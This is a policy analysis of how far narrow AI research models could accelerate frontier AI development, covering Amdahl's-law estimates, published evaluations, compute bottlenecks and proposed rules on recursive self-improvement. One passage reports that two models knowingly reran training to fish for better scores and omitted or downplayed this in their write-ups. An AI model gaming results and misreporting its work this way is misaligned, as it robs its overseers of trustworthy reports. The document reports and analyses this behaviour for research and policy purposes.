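Even if the tool did the coding instantly, research would speed up by a factor of only 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. This calculation uses Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

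| Share of the work the tool covers | Tool is 2 times faster | Tool is 10 times faster | Tool is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

A tool that did 30% of AI research work instantly would save less time than one that doubled the speed of 90% of it. If a company's next flagship model would normally take 12 months, making 30% of the work ten times faster would bring it forward by about three months, while making 90% of the work ten times faster would bring it forward by nearly ten.

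The example model's job includes all five stages of research, but there is good evidence that small models can do the work only for coding and running experiments. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of a frontier company's research time those stages take. Epoch AI has divided such a company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, but the number of tasks in a stage doesn't show how many hours the stage takes.

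Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. In practice, a team with nearly free code might build better tools for analysing results and so need less of its scientists' time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general ceiling. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the company has unlimited computing to run it, research capacity rises by at most a factor of:

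1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. At σ = 0, no such substitution is possible, and the formula gives the same ceilings as Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is about 2 for a tool that covers 30% of the tasks and 100 for one that covers 90%. A narrow tool could therefore speed up research somewhat more than the table shows, but still far less than a tool that covered nearly everything.

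### How well general models do the other stages

Staff or a large general model would have to do whatever the narrow tool could not. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested general models on this kind of work with InnovationEval, which measures whether an AI agent can discover a training method as good as one that people recently found.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

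On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement but made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When their methods did not work, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. If a company can't trust such reports, its staff have to check every result, which is work the tool does not speed up.

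Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad experiments. No model matched the original result, even when the researchers gave them the paper's text. So the agents had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less clearly defined job. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on controlling a language model's persona and the other on detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing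 them for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but they dropped promising ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both runs finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

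Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw similar failures. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and several of the researchers were publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch AI tested that limited version, Anthropic's staff may have had a better research model than Epoch AI's result suggests.

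The models have improved since then, but probably not enough to remove the problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Can developers train judgement separately?

The agents in these tests ran on some of the most broadly capable models available in mid-2026 but still lacked good research judgement. This doesn't show that a small model could learn judgement as a separate skill. Some of the failures were general weaknesses in managing a long project, such as losing track of time and forgetting instructions. A small specialised model would probably share them unless its developer trained it specifically for long projects.

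Some evidence suggests that developers can train parts of judgement directly. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 described earlier was much better than untuned frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would work. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If such reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, a developer could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning. But the reviewers saw only bad papers from the agents, so they may reject everything.

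Agents do much better when they can measure progress. In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception. Their best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A good measure of success may therefore matter more than whether a task counts as "research" or "engineering".

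None of these tests included a small specialist. A direct test would give a small model trained on research decisions the same open questions as a frontier model and have the same experts grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues say it is also unclear how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving scores on well-defined measures, a narrow tool could cover far more than 30% of the work.

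### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

Internal figures from AI companies cover researchers working with AI, rather than AI working alone on a project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday counted as eight hours. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025.

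Agent-workdays measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not what it gains from them. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts the same as one that fixes a serious bug. The rise in experiments is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's computing capacity grew a lot over the same period.

OpenAI's figures on delegated tasks are closer to a measure of output. The agents' success rate generally rose between January and July, but an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figures leave out sessions where the classifier was uncertain. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects a smaller speedup in its overall progress than in these figures.

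The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports figures that Anthropic published in June. The company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output.

Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated that eight times the code implies more than twice the output per researcher, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Under Amdahl's law, if coding had been half of the work and the rest were a strict bottleneck, the amount of useful code could only double. An eightfold rise means that coding was a much larger share of the work, that code can replace some of the other work, or that much of the new code is less useful.

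Surveys have a different problem, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

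METR then published its own assessment in November. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

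The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's uncertain guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

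If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase, it raised the pace by about 72%. By Amdahl's law, a tool that made its part of the work ten times faster would have to cover about 47% of the research to have the same effect. This comparison is rough because points on a benchmark scale are not units of research.

All these measurements concern large general models, which staff use for many kinds of work. They do not show what a small specialist model would achieve alone, or what it would add for a company that already has a large model. Suppose the example model's developer already uses its flagship for research, and the specialist model doubles the speed of 30% of the work that remains. Development would be 1.18 times as fast, and a flagship due in 12 months would arrive a little less than two months early. A company without a large model of its own could gain much more from the specialist model, but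 it could also use another developer's large model.

### When experiments have to wait for chips

Faster coding does not shorten a training run. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP takes about seven hours on the thousand H100s that trained the example model, and one of 10^24 FLOP takes 29 days.

Suppose a team's chips can run 20 experiments a month, but its engineers can prepare only 10. A tool that triples the engineers' speed lets them prepare 30, but the chips can still run only 20, so the team's output doubles. Even faster coding would not raise it further. The tool can still help if it picks the best 20 experiments to run or finds a smaller experiment that would answer the same question. Economists would call this substituting research labour for computing.

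In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this substitution can go. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company responds to cheaper chips by using much more computing per employee, that suggests computing can replace labour, and probably the reverse. The result is again an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labour and computing can largely replace each other; near 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing.

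The first specification compares labour with total research computing and estimates the elasticity at 2.58. The second compares labour with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, and estimates it at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results disagree because they use different prices for computing. The price of a single operation fell sharply compared with wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, as one would expect if computing can replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Companies kept spending more on experiments even as each one became more expensive, which suggests that experiments were hard to replace.

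Suppose labour and computing have equal weight in research, and a tool multiplies labour by ten while the number of chips stays the same. Total research effort rises to about 4.6 times its original level if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, but does not rise if the elasticity is zero.

The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training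 runs only 10%. The definitions may differ, but by that estimate experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs, far more than the assumed third. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote this later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

More recent evidence is mixed. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But OpenAI lists compute among the factors that limit its progress, and expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

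Better evidence should be possible. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on unreliable data and that experiments are the best way to get better data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Tools that make training cheaper

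A narrow tool can ease the compute bottleneck if it reduces the compute needed for training, as AlphaEvolve did on a small scale at Google. If a tool halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A model specialized in kernels or training recipes could have the largest effect for its size this way.

But the company may use the compute it saves to train a more capable flagship. Suppose the flagship takes 10^25 FLOP to train and each useful experiment takes a tenth of that, so a company with 10^26 FLOP for experiments can run 100. If training becomes twice as efficient and the company keeps testing at the old level of capability, it can run 200. If it still trains the flagship with 10^25 FLOP to get a better model, and useful experiments still need a tenth of that, it can run only 100. For this reason, Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms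 do not increase the number of experiments near the frontier.

Some savings also have a low limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels that already use 50% of a chip's capacity, which no tool can make more than twice as efficient. And if two necessary steps each take half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one can only halve the total. Training methods have more room for improvement, but better ones are harder to find and test.

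General models are also improving at this kind of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. One task in a pilot is weak evidence about research in general, but a company might build a specialist model for exactly this sort of task. If each new general model brings a similar gain, the specialist has to improve as quickly to remain worth using.

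METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found no appreciable acceleration in algorithmic optimisation overall. METR called this something of a puzzle, because AI had cheaply beaten the best known answers to several problems in January. Companies may be keeping their best improvements out of the public record, or the problems that AI solves most easily may not be the ones that hold back progress.

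### One-off gains and feedback loops

Suppose the example model rewrites the company's kernels and makes training 20% cheaper. Every later training run benefits, but the next saving is no easier to find. This one-off gain keeps the company ahead of where it would have been, but the lead doesn't grow each year.

A feedback loop begins if the company uses the savings in training to build a better research model, which then finds more savings. The loop gains strength only if each round produces a larger gain than the one before. In a simplified example, the first gain is 10%. If each round produces 60% of the previous gain, the next rounds add 6%, 3.6% and 2.2%, and the total levels off at about 25%. If each round produces 120% of the previous gain, the gains keep growing.

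Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more exactly. They ask what happens when algorithms become 1% more efficient, while the number of staff and chips stays the same. Progress speeds up without further help if:

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage change in yearly progress that comes directly from algorithms being 1% more efficient. It is usually well below 1, because easy improvements run out. The other two variables describe how better algorithms affect progress through AI. c is the percentage change in AI capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient, and b is the percentage change in yearly progress from 1% more capability.

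They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate whether the condition holds. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both been growing threefold a year, so that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. The loop then sustains itself if doubling efficiency at least doubles research productivity, which requires each extra point to raise productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, and the loop fades.

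This estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the requirement from 15% to about 7% under the same formula, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But the requirement is higher than 15% if research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year because companies now run so many agents. Cunningham and colleagues think the return from each point has been increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

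METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, but this could be the result of either a feedback loop or a one-off improvement in tools. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. With a feedback loop, the pace would keep rising even after the numbers of staff and chips stopped growing. Both are still growing, so a loop is hard to detect.

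The condition depends only on abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could therefore accelerate in this narrow sense without becoming much better at most other work. So a research model could be part of a loop without being general, and a legal test for generality could miss it.

They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of training until another part becomes the bottleneck. This seems the more likely result for a small specialist in late 2026. Its size would help at first, because the company could retrain the example model in about two months for a few million dollars and apply each improvement quickly. But if the model only got better at code and kernels, staff would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. For the improvements to continue, each new version would have to choose more of the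 experiments itself or find ways to run them with fewer chips.

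## Rules aimed at the developer, the capability or the research

The last premise of the argument against compute thresholds is that no other rule would cover the model or how its developer uses it. This is largely true under the laws in force in December 2026. But lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules that depend on the developer's size, its AI's capabilities or its research practices. Some of these would make the premise false, at least for large companies.

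Suppose two companies, a large lab and a startup, each own a copy of the example model. The large lab spends more than $10 billion a year on AI, has computing power equal to 500,000 H100s and sells a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The startup spends $50 million a year, rents a thousand H100s and has never trained anything larger than the example model.

### Regulating large developers

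People in AI policy have long debated whether to regulate AI models or their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a third approach, regulating large AI developers as companies. Entity-based rules depend on facts about the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ball now works at OpenAI, a company that any such rule would cover.

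Once a company's spending passed the limit, its duties could extend to all its AI work. At the large lab, they would cover the example model, its scaffold and the experiments it runs. The lab couldn't avoid these duties by splitting the model into five smaller ones or distilling it from a larger one. Regulators wouldn't need to decide whether the model was general-purpose or on the market, and they could take the spending figure from the company's accounts.

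The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's June framework also count spending, but only for companies that have a model above a compute threshold. A test based on spending alone would cover a company that spends heavily but builds only specialized models.

The startup would be exempt, since $50 million is a twentieth of the $1 billion limit in Anthropic's framework. How much this matters depends on what the startup could do with faster research. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost eight years on its thousand H100s, so even doubling the pace of its research would not soon bring it near the frontier. It would first have to buy or rent far more chips, and the cost might put it over the limit.

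At $3 per chip-hour, the computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $210 million. A company that copied a known training method could skip most of the experiments and train such a model for well under $1 billion. A spending test would miss that company, while SB 53 would cover it if the model were general. Legislators could close both gaps by covering any company that meets either the spending test or SB 53's test, though the startup with the example model would still meet neither.

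The main drawback of a pure spending test is that it covers companies whose research has little to do with frontier AI. For example, a carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on driver-assistance software. Exempting such companies would require some judgement about what kind of AI they build, and the spending test was meant partly to avoid such judgements.

### A lower threshold for research models

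A lower compute threshold for AI research models could cover both companies. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models, at 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler discuss thresholds for particular fields, and Weil and colleagues would let regulators add models that lead in one domain. None of the laws and bills described so far has a threshold for AI research.

Suppose a law covered any model above 10^24 FLOP that was "trained mainly for AI research". Training data would be a poor test of which models qualify, because ordinary code teaches many of the same skills. Even code unrelated to machine learning, such as a payroll program, makes a model a better programmer and so a better research engineer. General practice with code and tools made MLExpert better at Kaggle competitions before it was trained to imitate any research runs.

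The word "mainly" is also a problem. The best small specialists are general models with some extra training, which can take very little compute. For Qwen2.5-3B, the extra training took at most 0.2% of the compute used for the starting model. A test based on how the developer used most of the training compute would miss such a model, although it would probably cover the example model.

The law could instead cover any model trained with reinforcement learning on machine-learning tasks. That would include the small specialist models, but probably also most leading general models, since their developers want them to program well.

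The remaining test is the developer's purpose, which regulators could judge from internal plans, the rewards used in training and who has access to the model. The example model would qualify at both companies because each built it for its own researchers. But either company could open the model to all its engineers and describe it as a general coding assistant. In the US, the model would then face only the general threshold, which is far higher. A purpose test could therefore reverse a company's current incentive to call its model narrow.

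Mistakes would do less harm if the threshold were only a first filter, which is how *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds. A coding model caught by the threshold by mistake would then need only a short test. The main drawback would be that many companies would have to check whether the rule applied to them, because thousands could afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

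### Thresholds for autonomous AI research

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The European Commission can already designate a model below its compute threshold on this basis. For AI research, the hard part is defining the capability.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* defines two thresholds, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. A company crosses the first when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". The test is whether the company would lose more productivity in software research by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

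The test covers all of a company's agents together, so it doesn't matter whether the work comes from one large model or several small ones. If agents make a company S times as productive, losing them costs it this share of its output:

1 − 1/S

If losing half the staff would halve the output, the company crosses the threshold when S reaches 2. But if the company spends much of its time waiting for chips, losing half the staff might cut output by only 30%, and the threshold would be 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI has raised the pace of progress by about 72%, so losing AI would slow progress by about 42%. That is below the threshold on the first assumption (50%) and above it on the second (30%). The comparison is rough, because METR measured benchmark scores and the definition is about productivity.

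At the large lab, the example model would count towards the total but would be unlikely to cross the threshold alone. If it made development 1.18 times as fast, as in the earlier example, losing it would slow development by 15%. The startup might cross the threshold more easily. If six people there let agents write nearly all their code, losing the agents could well be worse than losing three colleagues. But that would reflect the startup's reliance on AI rather than its effect on the speed of AI development in general.

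A company crosses the second threshold when its agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. These capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents must be able to reach them with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give, and with less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers. If the largest models use 10^27 FLOP, the limit is 10^29 FLOP, which is 50,000 times the compute used to train the example model. So "little compute" can still mean far more than the startup has. The paper acknowledges that nobody may ever cross this threshold.

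The paper recommends two safeguards before each threshold. Before the first threshold, developers should thoroughly understand how their models are trained and tested, even if agents do the work, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing resources. Before the second, they should be able to protect their software from theft and quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. All four safeguards would make sense for a company using the example model to work on its flagship model.

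The thresholds are not ready to be legal triggers. The paper calls them "communication tools, not triggers for action", and a company can't measure its reliance on AI by laying off half its staff. The paper suggests tracking how much code AI agents write on their own, how long a task they can complete and how helpful staff find them. Such figures have been hard to interpret at OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator that waited for clear proof might act too late, because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, by the paper's estimate.

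### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The companies would measure AI ability by perplexity, another way of expressing Jakub Pachocki's measure of how well a model predicts text.

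To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a sample of text and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Models split text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison has to adjust for this, for example by measuring the error per character.

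A sample of mostly general text would underrate a specialist model. Suppose the large lab's flagship has a perplexity of 6 on general text and 4 on research code and experiment logs, while the example model has 12 on general text and 3 on the research material, which it therefore predicts better. On a sample with 90% general text and 10% research material, the example model's perplexity would be about 10.4 and the flagship's 5.8. A limit based on that sample would restrict the flagship long before the example model.

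Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, whose gains it does not reflect.

Combining many benchmarks into one score would catch gains from reinforcement learning but could still underrate a specialized model. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests monitoring frontier models with such an index, for example the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including some private tests that companies can't train for. The example model might lead on research tasks and still get a low overall score. Regulators could avoid this by scoring AI research separately and applying the limit to that score, but they would need a good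 test of research ability, and existing tests mostly measure engineering.

### Conditional pacing

Other proposals would regulate the research itself. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to a letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The employees had asked the US government to help build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP found the word "pace" vague and proposed a conditional version of pacing.

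The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

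The condition exists because the evidence is mixed. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but also notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in general capabilities as of August 2026. People who disagree about whether research will pass a certain threshold might still agree on what to do if it does, since those who think it is out of reach give up little by agreeing.

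IFP leaves the thresholds for later analysis, so it is unclear whether this would cover the example model. A threshold based on the speed of progress would probably cover the large lab but not the startup. One based on letting AI work without supervision could cover both. In the meantime, IFP recommends measures that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small, including a law on transparency about automated research and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

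Lifland and colleagues suggest a more specific rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. They expect this to slow progress and to delay the point at which AI could sabotage research. The rule doesn't depend on size, so the example model would have to wait as long as any other. It would lose more than most because its developer can retrain it in about two months, and a nine-month wait would remove the advantage of fast updates. The startup would also have to wait if the rule applied to companies of every size.

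The drawback is that ordinary coding tools would also be nine months out of date whenever someone used them for AI research. Regulators would have to decide whether a small round of fine-tuning restarts the nine-month delay, and a company could keep improving the scaffold during the delay.

### Disclosing and capping research compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit how much of its computing a company can spend on making AI more capable. Both work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies would first have to disclose how they use their chips, in four steps:

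1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, who ran it and what it was for.
2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't.
3. The company publishes the shares.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

In their illustration, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing used to advance capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway improvement in AI, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to solve the problem, and want governments to use it to set up longer-lasting rules.

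A short delay is what simple arithmetic would suggest. Going from 66% to 15% cuts capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing grew 3.4-fold a year, the lower of the two growth rates that Kumar and Manning used, research would be back at its old level after:

log(4.4) / log(3.4) ≈ 1.2 years

The cap would hardly affect the training of the example model, which uses 1,000 of the large lab's 500,000 chips, or 0.2%. But it would limit the experiments the model designs and the flagship it helps build. It suits this problem better than a threshold on the model's own training, because it applies to the resource that faster coding can't replace.

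A cap would also make the example model more valuable. If the model found a way to halve the compute needed for each experiment, a 15% share would allow as many experiments as a 30% share did before. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same effect.

Under a percentage cap, the startup would have to leave most of its chips idle or give up its research, because it has no customers to use the other 85%. Exempting small companies would solve that, but the rule would then not cover the example model.

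Verification is the main difficulty. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks and warn that the basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat. A company might rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities work as something else. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, it is thirty times the share the example model's training would take.

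Even so, spot checks could find the training run. Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. Suppose the large lab hid the run among these projects, and together they used 11% of the lab's computing. The run would have about a 42% chance of appearing in one report and an 89% chance of appearing in at least one of the four that covered its 58 days. Someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

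### California's cap and the Becker bill

In November, the Governor of California recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement that would apply to both developing and using it. The cap would not cover either company's use of the example model as long as staff direct the work.

State Senator Josh Becker then introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to the bill's "speed limits". According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would cap the share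 of computing that companies devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

It is less clear when the limits would start. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes them as powers the office could use if it found AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or require that a minimum share of computing go to reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to consider less burdensome options.

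Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. If the large lab were one of them, its reports would have to account for the computing the example model uses. A restriction on automated research could also apply to the model directly, whatever its size. The waiting period might not apply to the model. According to one account, it covers new frontier models, so the lab could use the example model immediately, but according to another, it covers models that automate AI research.

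The startup would almost certainly be exempt. That keeps the burden on companies that can afford it, although Becker said the cost of the independent checks is still unknown.

Other bills would go further. Focal News reports that State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. In Congress, Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Neither proposal depends in principle on model size, so either could cover both companies if its definition were broad enough.

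### Defining recursive self-improvement

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that such a ban would have a clear meaning. He distinguishes a single, bounded improvement from a change to the process that produces further improvements. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether it would matter if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. Lorica is generally cautious about new AI regulation and thinks a catastrophe unlikely, but someone much more worried would have the same difficulty defining the ban.

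Suppose the example model writes a kernel that makes training 20% cheaper. If the company uses the kernel only to train its chatbot, this is a bounded improvement. If it also uses the kernel to train the next version of the example model, the improvement becomes part of a loop. An inspector who saw only the kernel could not tell the two cases apart, because the model has done the same work in both.

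A definition based on human involvement has a different weakness. *Trust but Verify* defines recursive self-improvement as AI fully automating AI research, which is close to the governor's "without human input". Under either wording, a company might avoid the rule by having one engineer approve the model's plans each week. Lawmakers could require meaningful approval, but *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for this remain unclear. If lawmakers removed the condition, the rule could cover any programmer who uses AI to write training code.

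The Becker bill would need such a definition to cap the share of computing used for recursive self-improvement, and the revised FRONTIER Act would need one to make recursive self-improvement a category of risk.

Larsen and Dean mostly avoid the problem by counting all computing that advances capabilities, whether people or AI direct it. Their rule would limit ordinary research too, and they admit that "capabilities" is also hard to define. Lifland and colleagues instead propose requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and perhaps 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. Auditors would not have to judge whether that work was really about safety, because a company would have little reason to publish capabilities research that its competitors could use.

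Lorica prefers a rule that companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors, though he doubts a company's own assessment would be enough. That rule needs no definition of a loop, and it could cover the example model at both companies. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first. Neither company ever releases the example model, so this requirement would stop them from using it at all.

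### The options compared

The table assumes that each proposal works as its supporters intend and that humans still direct the example model's work.

| Option | Large lab | Startup | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending test for developers | Covered | Not covered | Includes big spenders far from the frontier |
| Lower compute threshold for research models | Covered if the definition fits | Covered if the definition fits | Hard to separate research models from coding models |
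| "Most internal research and engineering" automated | Counts together with the lab's other agents | Possibly covered, even with little effect on AI progress | Hard to measure, and may come too late |
| Limit on perplexity or a general index | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Underrates specialists; perplexity also misses reinforcement learning |
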